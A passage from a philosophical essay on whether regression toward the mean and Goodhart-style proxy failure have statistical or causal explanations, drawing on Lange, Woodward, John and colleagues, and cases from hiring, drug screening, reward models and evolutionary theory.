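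Ariew and colleagues accept that deducing a pattern isn't enough to explain it. They also require an explanation to show how the pattern would have differed if the population's statistical properties had been different. They take this requirement from the philosopher James Woodward's work on causal explanation, but they don't require the pattern to depend causally on those properties.

Marc Lange, another philosopher, calls explanations of this kind "really statistical" and says they work by showing that a result is "a statistical fact of life". One of his examples is that the students with the lowest scores on one exam tend not to have the lowest scores on the next. Roski objected in 2021 that every supposed example is either a causal explanation or no explanation at all. Lange's *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (2022) replies that a causal reading misses the insight these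 explanations provide, and that they answer the question "why?" instead of rejecting it. Lange also limits them to collective facts, so regression could explain what tends to happen to low scorers but not what happened to one student.

Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, goes further than either, holding that causal histories can't deepen a regression explanation, even though the facts it explains are part of the causal world. He thinks Hacking, and Ariew and colleagues, were right to call these explanations autonomous but didn't identify what makes them so. He also thinks Lange misunderstood statistical autonomy when he argued that a conjunction of causal histories could, in principle, also explain the facts that regression explains.

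### Objections from causes and conditions

In their *Review of Marc Lange, Because Without Cause*, Povich and Craver object that a deduction can often be reversed when an explanation can't. If scores on two exams are imperfectly correlated, it follows that extreme scorers on one tend to be less extreme on the other. One can also deduce the imperfect correlation from this tendency, but nobody would accept that deduction as an explanation of why the correlation is imperfect. Something other than the mathematics must therefore determine which direction is explanatory. They suggest that really statistical explanations may be stripped-down causal ones, which describe how a system with chancy causes behaves by default.

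Krashniak and Lamm raise a different problem, about the conditions that the mathematics requires. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler had argued that regression toward the mean explains how children can vary around their parents while the spread of heights stays the same. They reply that a stable spread implies regression, but regression does not imply a stable spread. Suppose children keep a fraction b of their parents' deviation from the average, and new variation with variance w is added. If the parents' variance is σ², the children's variance is

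b²σ² + w

which equals σ² only if w = (1 − b²)σ². In the height example, b is 0.7 and σ² is 4, so w would have to be about 2.0. It is actually about 5.9, and the children vary more than their parents even though heights regress.

This also corrects Ariew and colleagues, who write that a normal curve in one generation entails a normal curve with the same mean and variance in later ones. That follows only if b and w also have the right values. Krashniak and Lamm argue that only a causal account of inheritance, which Mendelian genetics eventually supplied, could explain why real populations have values that keep the spread stable.

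A similar point comes up in psychology, where people who do badly on a test often overestimate how well they did. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* attributes this pattern to statistics alone and fits it almost perfectly with a simple model. But the model has to include the limits on possible scores, since someone near the bottom of the scale has little room to underestimate. The paper also criticises writers who cite regression toward the mean without further justification, and argues that each application must come with its own account of how the effect arises.

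Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects statistical explanations of outcomes altogether. He holds that to explain something is to show what it depends on, and so what would have made it different. Suppose a radium atom decays within an hour. The probability of decay doesn't explain why this atom decayed, because the atom might also have decayed, or not, under a different probability. Quantum mechanics does explain the probability itself, for instance by showing how a particle's chance of passing through a barrier depends on its energy and on the barrier.

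Woodward applies the same reasoning to frequencies. Even in a very large sample of radium, the share of atoms that decay is only highly likely to be close to the expected share. So the theory explains the expected share but not the share that actually decays. This is stricter than most philosophers would accept, and he acknowledges that many readers will find it incredible that a very high probability of melting doesn't explain why an ice cube melted.

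On Woodward's view, causes can still explain chancy events. Suppose a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis, and nobody else does. Syphilis explains why one patient has paresis, because the patient would not have had it otherwise. It doesn't explain why another patient with syphilis escaped paresis, even though escaping was more likely. Woodward therefore accepts that the same circumstances can't explain an outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another, a principle that the philosopher Wesley Salmon formulated and rejected.

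### Why high scorers disappoint

Suppose applicants' true values average 70, and true value and noise are independent Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 10. Applicants who score 90 are then worth 80 on average. But about 8% of them are worth 90 or more, and they took the same noisy test as those who disappointed the firm. By Salmon's principle, the noisiness of the test can't explain why one particular hire did worse than expected. Lange would agree about the single hire, since he limits really statistical explanations to collective facts. Explaining that hire's result would require citing something like a lucky guess on the test.

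The collective fact, that applicants who score 90 have an average true value of only 80, is a much better candidate. It meets the conditions that Ariew and colleagues set. If the firm halved the variance of the noise, the average true value would rise to about 83.3. If the noise came from lenient marking instead of nerves, but had the same distribution and was still independent of true value, the average would stay at 80. Lange can call the shortfall a statistical fact of life, because an applicant usually needs some luck to score far above the average.

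On Woodward's account, one can also explain the *expected* shortfall by showing how it depends on the variances of true value and noise. He would deny only that this explains the average shortfall in an actual group of hires. For most purposes the difference is small. Among 10,000 hires who each scored 90, the average true value would almost certainly be within 0.3 points of the expected 80.

Witteveen's claim is plausible here too. A researcher could find out how each of the 10,000 came to score 90, and learn that one had guessed well and another had practised a similar question the night before. But the same kinds of luck, good and bad, occurred throughout the pool. Good luck is more common among these applicants because the firm selected them for their high scores, and the individual histories would add nothing to that explanation.

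Roski's objection still has some force, because the calculation assumes that luck on the test has no effect on later performance. If a lucky score gave new employees confidence and made them better at the job, they would disappoint the firm less. So the explanation does rely on a causal assumption, as Povich and Craver suspect. But the assumption is modest. The earlier proof showed that any independent error with a finite mean, whatever its source, inflates the winner's score on average if it sometimes decides who wins.

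### Why harder selection lowered true value

If a firm hired worse programmers from pools of two thousand applicants than from pools of fifty, regression toward the mean would poorly explain the decline, because high scorers also regress when larger pools give better hires. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, scores with the same correlation to true value gave a rising curve under Gaussian noise and a rise and fall under heavy-tailed noise. An imperfect score can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall, so by Salmon's principle its imperfection alone can't explain the fall.

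For the same reason, regression to the mean can explain the shape of a curve only with an extra assumption. Magnetic storms on Earth seem to stop getting stronger once the solar wind that drives them is strong enough. *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* attributes this levelling off to random errors in measuring the solar wind, which bias the apparent relation between solar wind and storm strength. The bias must be nonlinear to have this effect, because a linear bias would make the line less steep without bending it. In the hiring case, too, Gaussian noise reduces the slope of the calibration curve but leaves it straight, and a decline requires a curve that bends downward.

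The decline depends on how common very large errors are, or on whether errors depend on true value. People can often change the causes of both. The test described earlier averages one gross marking mistake per 100,000 scripts. Suppose each mistake puts the script at the top. A pool of 100,000 applicants then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such script. If a second marker catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance falls to about 10%. This greatly reduces the damage at the very top, but an ordinary applicant who scores 90 will still be worth about 80. The decline and the disappointment therefore need different explanations, because they depend on different features of the error.

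Woodward's remarks about coins apply here. People can change a coin's probability of landing heads by changing how its weight is distributed, but they can't change the probability on its own. Likewise, a firm can make the tail of its errors lighter only by changing something that produces the errors, such as the marking or the format of the test. An explanation that stops at "the errors have a heavy tail" correctly identifies what the curve depends on, but omits what the firm would need to know to change the curve.

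The reversal objection also becomes sharper. Independent error never makes the calibration curve fall, whatever the population, if and only if the error is log-concave. One can therefore deduce the shape of the error from the curves as well as the curves from the error. The theorem alone treats the two facts symmetrically, but only the error explains the curves. The natural reason is causal, since the marking produces the errors and the errors then affect who gets the job.

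Unlike the disappointment, the decline is also a difference between the results of two policies, hiring from fifty applicants and hiring from two thousand. Saying that the larger pool *lowered* the firm's result implies a claim about what would have happened with the smaller one. Someone who thinks that really statistical explanations describe no causal relations therefore has more to defend here than in Galton's case.

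The case for a purely statistical explanation is weaker for the decline, because explaining the decline requires particular facts about the error, and the causes of those facts differ across domains.

### If the tail is itself a statistical fact

A defender of statistical explanation can reply that a heavy tail is a statistical property, just as a variance is. The theorem about heavy tails and bounded true value holds however the errors arose, and it shows what would have happened if the tail had been lighter. Ariew and colleagues require nothing more. The variance of Gaussian noise and the stable spread of human heights also have causes, so if an explanation failed because its assumptions had causes, Galton's would fail too.

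The reply also draws support from cases with different causes. Misplaced hydrogen atoms in a docking program and marking mistakes on a test have nothing physical in common, yet both can fill the top ranks of a large pool. A researcher who described each case only in causal detail might never notice the similarity. Ariew, Rohwer and Rice (2017), in *Galton, reversion and the quincunx*, object that philosophers' emphasis on causes pervades even discussions of non-causal explanation, and this example supports their complaint. A limited form of Witteveen's claim can also survive, namely that once we know the joint distribution of true value and error, the histories of particular winners add nothing to our understanding of why the curve falls.

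The reply seems right that a decline can have a statistical explanation. But that explanation depends on errors that are heavy-tailed or larger for worse candidates. Many noisy scores have neither kind of error, so regression toward the mean, or noise in general, is not enough to explain a decline. Explaining the disappointment also requires assumptions about error, so the two explanations differ in degree. Nearly every real score meets the assumptions behind the disappointment, but the decline depends on errors so rare, or so closely tied to true value, that past scores may not reveal them.

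Even knowing the whole distribution of errors may not be enough, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's power-law example showed. A selector would also have to identify which candidates have the large errors, and the most practical way to do that is usually to find out what produces them. Someone who uses the reply to defend premise 6 therefore has to do this work for each domain, which premise 5 was supposed to make unnecessary.

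## Whether shared mathematics is a shared mechanism

Suppose one theorem explains both why a firm's hires get worse as its applicant pool grows and why false hits fill the top ranks of a very large drug library. Premise 6 of the argument for universality assumes that these declines have the same cause. Whether they do depends on which of at least three meanings of "same cause" is intended.

### A common event, matching parts or a common structure

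Two things can have the same cause because one earlier event led to both. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), gave the example of two lamps in a room that go out at once. Both bulbs may have burned out by chance, but a blown fuse is more likely. Or suppose two firms buy their hiring test from the same publisher, and there is a 10% chance that someone has leaked the questions. Each firm has a 60% chance of a bad hire after a leak and a 10% chance otherwise. The two firms will both make a bad hire in 4.5% of cases, twice as often as if their results were unrelated. Once we know whether the questions leaked, one firm's bad hire is no further evidence about the other's. Reichenbach took this as the mark of a common cause.

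Rise-and-fall curves in different domains don't have a common cause of this kind. No single event caused both the grading errors in a hiring test and the misplaced hydrogen atoms in a docking program. Common causes do occur within a domain, for instance if several reward models overrate long answers because they learned from the same human ratings.

Two things can also have the same cause because the same type of mechanism produced each. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism by its parts, their activities, and how they fit together to produce a regular result. For example, two pendulum clocks from different makers may both run slow in summer because heat lengthens the pendulum. Noisy selection in different domains usually doesn't involve the same type of mechanism. An examiner adds up marks wrongly, a program puts an atom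 in the wrong place, and a firm's first customers attract more customers. These processes share no parts or activities. One could describe all three as "something that raises a candidate's score", but almost any two processes match if they are described that generally.

Finally, the same abstract structure can exist in different materials. A weight bouncing on a spring and the charge in a simple electric circuit obey equations of the same form:

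m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0

Friction (c) has the same role in the first equation as electrical resistance (R) in the second. An engineer who knows that friction makes the weight stop bouncing can therefore predict that resistance will make the current die out.

Noisy selection can meet this third standard. In the hiring example with Laplace error, the chance that the top scorer is good levels off at e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. In the industry where firms keep their Laplace luck for life, the share of survivors who are skilled levels off at the same value. The values match because a good candidate or skilled firm needs one unit less luck than a bad or unskilled one, and at the extremes that makes the required luck e times as likely.

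There is a good case for counting this structure as a shared cause. People can use it to predict the effects of a change. For example, a lighter tail would remove the decline, whatever the error consists of. They can also use what they learn in one field in another. Denrell and colleagues worked out in 2017 how the shape of the distribution of luck affects a population of firms. A reader of that paper could have predicted much of what Gui and colleagues proved in 2026 about choosing among a language model's answers. But both results concern mathematical models, and whether real firms or real reward models have this structure is a separate question.

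The shared structure must also be specific enough to produce the result. All noisy proxies share an equation, but that equation is compatible with every shape of curve. Predicting a fall from independent noise also requires comparing the tails of the distributions of error and true value, as Maier and colleagues do, and fewer domains share that more detailed structure.

### Proxy failure as one mechanism

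John and colleagues give the most developed argument for a single mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. They describe every case in the same terms. A *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. The regulator may be a government, a market, a population of peahens or the part of the brain that ranks possible actions. The agents may be citizens, companies, peacocks or habits. The argument has three propositions:

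- A regulator will typically use a proxy, because it can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence, and it still has to rank its options.
- Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
- They diverge when nothing in the system counteracts this pressure.

The pressure arises only when agents gain or lose according to the proxy and the system is complex enough that some causes raise the proxy without raising the goal as much. Feedback then favours whatever raises the proxy with the least effort. For example, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists for each keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

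The typists knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that proxy failure doesn't require intent. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to reach one. In one Virginia opossum litter, an observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but a less healthy newborn that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier rival. The newborns don't plan this, but selection favours strong forearms because those that fail to reach a teat starve.

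*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from research on AI that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. The claim about intent seems right, since nobody intends a marking mistake either. But calling the gap a property of the proxy is too strong, because in the tests by Gui and colleagues the risk from a reward model also depended on which language model had written the answers.

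The two conditions don't predict a rise-and-fall curve. A firm that hires on a test with independent Gaussian noise meets both, because applicants gain or lose by their scores and luck raises scores without raising true value. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected applicants keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and true value weakens among them, which is the kind of divergence John and colleagues expect. Their propositions concern how well the proxy tracks the goal, so even if they are correct, they don't establish that true value declines.

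John and colleagues also try to fit all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants into their mechanism, suggesting that the extremal variant is the regressional one generalised to nonlinear relations. This fits the calibration curve fairly well, since a rise followed by a fall requires a bend. But the bend determines whether harder selection does harm, so merging the two variants hides the difference that matters most to a selector. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Manheim and Garrabrant's work, that Goodhart effects arise through several mechanisms, including selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour.

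The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because John and colleagues accept that the physical mechanisms vary from case to case. They also say that it's unclear what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like, and that their hypothesis about complexity still needs rigorous testing. They are therefore describing an abstract structure whose mathematics nobody has yet written down.

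### The commentaries and the reply

The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 20 commentaries. Several commentators thought the account wasn't general enough. Pernu wanted to restate it in terms of adaptive control, the engineering theory of systems that adjust to changing conditions, and to drop words like "goal" and "agent". John and colleagues replied that a controller's target state is still a goal.

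Sadri and Paknezhad apply the account to drug developers who choose molecules by how tightly they bind to one protein instead of by their effects on a whole organism. They report that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs originated this way. They think the account fits this case perfectly but may need to be made more general to cover other research methods, because it is harder to identify what pushes the proxy away from the goal in those methods.

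Others think the cases are too different to group together. Bartlett objects that John and colleagues equate two kinds of selection. Natural selection keeps only what works now, while a person can choose a step that will help later. The reply is that the two are functionally equivalent, which is enough to explain why proxy failure occurs in both. This supports the claim that they share a structure, but not that their parts correspond. Bartlett's distinction still matters in practice, because people who can look ahead may respond to a rule before it has rewarded or eliminated anyone.

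Burns compares proxies with rules of thumb, such as three yes-or-no questions that help doctors choose a treatment for heart attack patients. Such a rule may fail because the body is complex, but it doesn't get worse with use. He suggests that proxies deteriorate when the regulator and the agents want different things, as in Hanoi, where officials wanted fewer rats and residents wanted a steady income. If he is right, the best remedy may be to bring their interests closer together rather than to find a better proxy. John and colleagues agree for cases where people share some interest, but point out that it makes no sense to speak of a shared interest in most non-human cases.

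The most useful objection comes from Kapeller and colleagues, who argue that only one of their three examples of failing proxies in science clearly fits the account. Citations fit because large fields attract researchers, whose citations then make those fields look even more important. Academic publishers' profits don't clearly fit, because margins of 20% to 40% reflect public subsidies, copyright and researchers' unpaid work, so profit was a poor measure of a publisher's performance from the start. The same is true of counting public appearances to measure how much a scientist helps society.

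In response, John and colleagues distinguish *closed* proxy failure, where optimising the proxy makes it a worse proxy, from *open* proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimisation. They add that the remedies can be opposite, because relying more on the proxy may help in open cases but tends to make closed cases worse.

Heavy-tailed noise doesn't fit this scheme. Gross marking mistakes exist before anyone uses the scores, as in an open failure, but choosing from a larger pool can make the result worse, as in a closed failure. Gaussian noise also exists before selection, but a larger pool then helps. Knowing whether the error came before the optimisation therefore doesn't tell a selector whether to optimise harder.

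### Bell curves

The central limit theorem is the best-known case of the same mathematics explaining a pattern in many different systems. Roughly, the theorem is that the sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian if their variances are finite and none of them dominates. In *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature*, Holmes and Ariew ask why such patterns are so common and stable, and why most lower-level details don't affect them. They start from an account by Ariew and colleagues, in which the pattern requires only random sampling and a large number of independent trials, whether those are coin tosses or measurements of soldiers' heights.

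These conditions aren't quite enough, since Cauchy errors can meet all of them and still have a Cauchy average. Holmes and Ariew extend the account with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions beyond certain constraints. For example, a fixed mean and variance give a Gaussian, and a fixed mean for a quantity that can't be negative gives an exponential distribution. The extended account also covers power laws. If a test has independent errors and the true value is bounded, Gaussian errors give a curve that keeps rising, exponential errors give one that levels off, and power-law errors give one that falls. So the same style of explanation covers all three shapes, and the constraints in each domain determine which one occurs.

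In *Why Are Normal Distributions Normal?* (2014), Aidan Lyon argues that scientists often have no good grounds for using the central limit theorem to explain why a particular quantity is Gaussian, and that in some cases the explanation is wrong. The theorem concerns causes whose effects add together. If the effects multiply instead, the result tends to be log-normal, which can look much like a Gaussian when the spread is small.

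This difference could matter for selection because log-normal error is heavy-tailed and Gaussian error isn't. Suppose an independent error is log-normal and true value is bounded. The curve must then eventually return to the baseline. If the standard deviation of the error's logarithm is 0.1, the logarithm of the density doesn't bend upward until the error reaches about 2.7 times its median. That happens less than once in 10²² draws, so no firm would ever see the fall. If the standard deviation is 1, the upward bend starts at the median, and a fall could begin at ordinary scores.

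Lyon's point also affects the complexity condition in John and colleagues' account. They suggest that complex systems may produce heavier tails, which would connect their account to the theorems about falling curves. This may be true when causes multiply or reinforce one another. But if a system is complex because many small, independent causes add up, the error becomes more nearly Gaussian and harder selection becomes safer. The amount of complexity therefore doesn't determine how heavy the tails are.

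A more basic difference between bell curves and rise-and-fall curves is that the central limit theorem mainly describes the middle of a distribution, while strong selection depends on its extremes. Suppose a score contains the sum of 100 independent errors, each following a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The sum looks roughly Gaussian near its centre, but it exceeds six standard deviations about once in 10,000 draws, compared with once in a billion for a true Gaussian. The highest score in a huge pool therefore still depends on the shape of the individual errors, even though adding them hides that shape near the centre.

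### Universality in physics

Physicists use *universality* to mean that very different materials behave in the same way under certain conditions. Just below a fluid's critical temperature, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour shrinks as a power of the distance from that temperature, with an exponent of about 0.33. In magnets with a single preferred axis, the magnetisation falls to zero with the same exponent. Physicists explain this with renormalisation, a technique that describes a material at coarser and coarser scales. Most of the differences between the liquid and the magnet disappear as the scale gets coarser.

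Robert Batterman and Collin Rice build on this in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). In one of their examples, a computer model of identical particles hopping around a grid reproduces the flow pattern of a real fluid in a pipe. They argue that sharing some features with the fluid is not enough for the model to explain it. One must also show why all the fluid's other details make no difference, which places the model and the fluid in the same *universality class*. Holmes and Ariew note that their own three questions resemble Batterman and Rice's.

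Lange objected in a 2015 reply that membership of a class doesn't account for the direction of the explanation. If the grid model belongs to the same class as water, then water belongs to the same class as the grid model, but nobody would use water to explain the grid model. He also argued that the proposal risks turning back into the view it opposes, since belonging to the class looks like one more feature they share.

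Noisy selection has something like universality classes. One class consists of the independent, heavy-tailed errors that return the curve to the baseline when true value is bounded. Within it, other details of the error distribution affect only how high the curve peaks and how soon it falls. There are several classes with different outcomes, so membership in one can't support a claim about every imperfect proxy. Lange's objection also applies here. A hiring test and a drug search may belong to the same class because both have heavy-tailed errors independent of true value. If so, those shared features explain both declines, and naming the class adds little beyond the fact that other details can be ignored.

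### A test based on interventions

For practical purposes, two domains share a mechanism if the same intervention works in both for the same reason. This test requires more than a matching equation, but it doesn't require the domains to have matching parts. People can sometimes carry it out, although it doesn't settle what a mechanism is.

Gross marking mistakes and docking artefacts probably share a mechanism, since the same remedy should work for both. That remedy is to measure the leading candidates again independently, with a second examiner for the scripts and a second scoring method for the molecules, because an error peculiar to one measurement seldom recurs in an independent one. A chemist could therefore learn from how the firm checks its scores, even though exam marking and docking have no parts in common.

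Manipulation and marking mistakes often fail the test. Moldoveanu, another commentator on John and colleagues, describes a salesperson whose quarterly commission is 10% of the first million dollars of sales, 15% of the second and 20% of anything above that. If she sells $4 million a year, she earns $400,000 in commission by spreading the sales evenly across the quarters, but $650,000 by closing them all in one. An auditor who recounted the sales would find them all genuine.

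Changing the measure doesn't necessarily help either. Hanoi's officials first paid for dead rats, but the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so they paid for tails instead. Live rats without tails then began to appear. John and colleagues quote a similar observation by Biagioli and Lippman that people can manipulate each new research metric in turn. Evolution can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Pregnant mammals once relied on a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable, and the embryos of primates and horses evolved to produce a substance that mimics the hormone.

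When a second measure does help against manipulation, it may do so for a different reason than it helps against noise. Suppose a firm hires the top scorer among 100 applicants, and true value and each test's noise both have variance 1. The winner's expected true value is 1.77 standard deviations above the applicant average with one test and 2.05 with the average of two, because independent errors partly cancel.

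Suppose instead that the errors come from gaming, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, and are as large as before when there is one test. If the same preparation works for both tests, adding a second test leaves the figure at 1.77. If each test requires separate preparation, the figure rises to 2.24, because each test carries half the weight and applicants game it half as much. But if the firm also doubled the prize, each test would matter as much as the single test did, and the figure would return to 1.77. Doubling the prize would not affect errors from marking luck. The second test therefore helps here by lowering the stakes of each test, not by cancelling errors.

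Using several measures at once has the same limitation. Browning and Veit, who study animal welfare, expect a few carefully chosen indicators to be more reliable than stress hormones alone. John and colleagues agree that the weaknesses of different measures may offset one another, but point out that if a regulator combines them into one score, that score is still a proxy that can fail. The measures need independent errors to protect against noise, but they need to be hard to game together to protect against manipulation.

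The test also divides the cases that John and colleagues group together. Keeping the rule secret may help against people who study it, like the typists, but it would do nothing about the newborn opossums, which don't know the rule. A proxy that nobody can raise without also raising the goal works in both cases, and for the same reason. Biologists call such a trait an *index signal*, and a firm might come close to one by watching applicants do the actual job for a week. This counts in favour of a common mechanism. But the advice amounts to "use a better proxy", and how to do that depends on how scores rise without true value in each case.

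Limiting optimisation looks like a better candidate, since it is the remedy in both the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues and the economists' case for weaker incentives. But pushing less hard helps with any curve that has passed its peak, whatever caused the peak, including plant growth plotted against water. The reasons it helps also differ. A smaller pool contains fewer freak errors, a less thorough optimiser sacrifices less of what the score leaves out, and lower pay gives employees less reason to learn to game the measure.

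Checking true value directly on a small sample would reveal a decline in any of these cases. John and colleagues cite Bryar and Carr's warning that a metric will drift unless someone regularly validates it by independent means. The repair would still depend on what caused the decline.

This test can group cases from different domains and separate cases within the same one. Marking mistakes in a hiring test belong with artefacts in a drug library, because measuring again independently fixes both. If candidates have memorised answers to the same hiring test, that case belongs with the salesperson's commission, since in both someone has studied the rule and the firm has to change what it rewards.

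## Whether a single Goodhart law survives

A second independent measurement can correct for marking mistakes in a hiring test and artefacts in a drug library, but it may not help when applicants have memorised the answers. Anyone who counts all three as instances of Goodhart's law needs a version of the law that covers them all, and there are two ways to state one.

The law could be a theorem, such as that true value eventually falls if it is bounded and the error is independent and heavy-tailed. This holds in every domain, but only because it is conditional, and a hospital manager can't learn from it whether waiting-time figures have errors of that kind. The law could instead be the claim that real proxies meet the theorem's conditions. The manager would learn something from that claim, but it may be false, and only data from hospitals could settle it. The argument for universality requires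 a single law with both the theorem's certainty and the second claim's information about real proxies.

How serious this dilemma is depends on which law one has in mind. There are at least four candidates, listed here from the widest to the narrowest:

- *Inflation*: selecting on a proxy raises the average error of the candidates chosen.
- *Weakening correlation*: proxy and true value become less correlated among the selected.
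- *Decline*: true value eventually falls as selection gets stronger.
- *Conditional decline*: true value eventually falls if the error has a heavier tail than true value, or is more variable among bad candidates.

### Inflation

Whatever group a selector picks from a pool, and by whatever method,

gain in average score = gain in average true value + gain in average error

where each gain is the group's average minus the pool's. This is only arithmetic, and it leaves open how the gain in score divides between the other two. When the error is independent of true value and has a finite mean, choosing the top scorer makes neither of them negative on average, as the earlier proof showed.

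Selected scores may not be inflated when the error depends on true value. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design speed. A company using them to find the windiest site may choose one that is windier than its reading. An exam with a maximum mark can likewise understate the ability of the very best applicants. Majka and El-Mhamdi note a similar effect in the Gaussian case when the error strongly offsets true value. Suppose true value has variance 4, the error has variance 1 and their covariance is −1.5. A candidate who scores 2 points above average then has an expected true value 2.5 points above average.

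Inflation is probably still the safest of the four laws to assume without local evidence, but it is not a reason to select less strictly. A firm that faces only inflation should expect its hires to perform worse than their scores indicate, but it should still hire the top scorer.

### Weakening correlation

This law holds for independent Gaussians. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation among the selected also tends to zero as selection gets stricter when Gaussian error depends on true value, unless the two are perfectly correlated. They also point out that, at any fixed level of strictness, some form of dependence would keep the correlation as close to 1 as one likes. So we may learn little from the limit about the selection people actually carry out.

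The law fails outright when true value has a heavier tail than the error. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and true value among the selected candidates rises toward 1, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed for power laws. For example, suppose the chance that true value exceeds t is t⁻³ for any t above 1, and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The correlation is about 0.65 in the whole pool and about 0.99 among candidates who score above 10, because the top scorers' errors vary about as much as anyone's but their true values vary far more. Strict selection makes the measure better in this case, which is the opposite of Strathern's saying.

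### Decline

The claim that selecting harder on a noisy proxy eventually lowers true value is false without further conditions. With independent Gaussian error, true value keeps rising, and with independent Laplace error it never falls. The claim is also hard to test on real proxies, because a fall that doesn't appear in any finite pool could still appear in a larger one.

Rising curves are also hard to recognise, because a firm could easily mistake a slow rise for a plateau. Gui and colleagues work out how quickly the top scorer's true value approaches the best possible one. If true values are spread evenly near the top of their range and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the shortfall in a large pool of n candidates is about σ/√(2 ln n). To halve it, the selector has to raise the number of candidates to the fourth power, for instance from 100 to 100 million.

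A defender could instead claim that true value declines within the range of selection people actually use. Experiments can test that claim, and so far it looks false as a generalisation. Only one of the 65 reward-model curves that Gui and colleagues measured showed a strict rise and fall.

### Conditional decline

The narrowest law is the closest to what the theorems prove, but it is still false as stated. In an earlier example, the error had a slightly heavier tail than the true value, yet the average true value of the selected items grew without limit.

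El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem about power laws appears to contain a mistake. In the theorem, the density of the error falls as x^(−β) and that of true value as x^(−γ). They state that the correlation among the selected becomes negative whenever γ exceeds β by less than 2, and they describe a constant in their formula as positive. But the constant has the same sign as γ − β − 1, so the correlation stays positive if γ exceeds β by less than 1, even though the error has the heavier tail.

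The repair is the condition that Kwa and colleagues used, that the error's tail must be heavier by more than a linear factor. Their theorem concerns everyone who scores above a threshold. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026), a paper on search guided by language models, expects the same limit for best-of-n but leaves the link unproved. A short argument supplies it. Let T(q) be the average true value of candidates above quantile q of the scores. For two or more candidates, the expected true value of the top scorer is

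B(n) = ∫₀¹ T(q) · n(n − 1)qⁿ⁻²(1 − q) dq

B(n) is a weighted average of T(q), and as n grows the weight moves to the strictest thresholds. If T(q) tends to the baseline as the threshold tightens, so does B(n). With independent error, B(n) first rises above the baseline, so in that case it must later fall.

The half of the law about bad candidates also needs correcting. Suppose good applicants are worth 80 and their scores are off by 2 points in either direction, while bad ones are worth 60 and their scores are off by 10. The bad applicants' scores vary more, but none can exceed 70, so adding applicants always helps. The theorem by Gui and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming Gaussian errors, which have no upper limit.

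These repairs apply only to a fixed pool. When a search varies its earlier winners to produce new candidates, the result also depends on the balance that mutation reaches, according to *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*. Each repair makes the law more secure but adds something a selector would have to learn about the domain before applying the law.

### The charge that natural selection is a tautology

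Critics have made a similar complaint about evolutionary theory. If "the fittest" means the organisms that survive, then "the survival of the fittest" can't be false. The philosopher Karl Popper once held that the principle of natural selection is true by definition and therefore not a scientific theory, since no observation could refute it. He later recanted. In *Are there a priori causal relations in evolutionary theory?*, Schlaepfer finds it remarkable that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober accepts the first half of this charge, that the principle is true by definition.

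Sober replies in *A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection* (2011) that a statement can be true a priori, or knowable without observation, and still describe causes. He argues that we always need observation to know that one event caused or promoted another, but that some claims about what *would* promote an event are mathematical truths. For example, if trait A is fitter than trait B and both are heritable, A's greater fitness would promote its spread. Biologists then have to find out whether it did so in a particular population.

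A less obvious example is the geneticist R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation consists of 40 males and 60 females, who will have 120 offspring between them. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average three each and the females two. Parents who produce mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and selection favours sons until the numbers are even. We can check this reasoning without an experiment, but we have to observe a given species to learn whether it mates at random, as the model assumes.

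In *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?* (2011), Lange and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argue that Sober has not shown that his examples can be both a priori and causal. They give the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. In their view, the numbers explain her failure but not causally, because she could not possibly have succeeded. They also compare fitness with opium's "dormitive virtue", a phrase that credits opium with the power to cause sleep without identifying the chemistry responsible.

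Elgin and Sober (2015), in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*, answer that every causal statement leaves out some important causes. A cause can also make its effect more likely without making it inevitable, so the strawberry example is a poor guide to biology. Having five sons and five daughters is an ordinary property of a parent, unlike a dormitive virtue.

This last point applies well to selection on a proxy. In the earlier example with Cauchy error, going from five applicants to a hundred would lower the chance of a good hire. That is a mathematical truth, but it concerns the size of the pool, an ordinary property that a firm can change. "Heavy-tailed error" looks more like a dormitive virtue, because it doesn't identify the mistakes that produce the large errors. Still, if Sober is right, a Goodhart law can be a theorem and also describe causes, which makes the first half of the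 dilemma less damaging.

The comparison also shows how such a law could become circular. Biologists can judge zebras' fitness before seeing which ones survive, because they can work out that faster zebras are more likely to escape predators. Similarly, a firm can learn about the errors in its scores by having a second examiner mark the scripts. But if its only evidence of heavy-tailed error is that its hires got worse, citing that error doesn't explain the decline. This mistake is easy to make because the error is the score minus the true value, so someone who has already seen a curve can always describe a pattern of error that would produce it.

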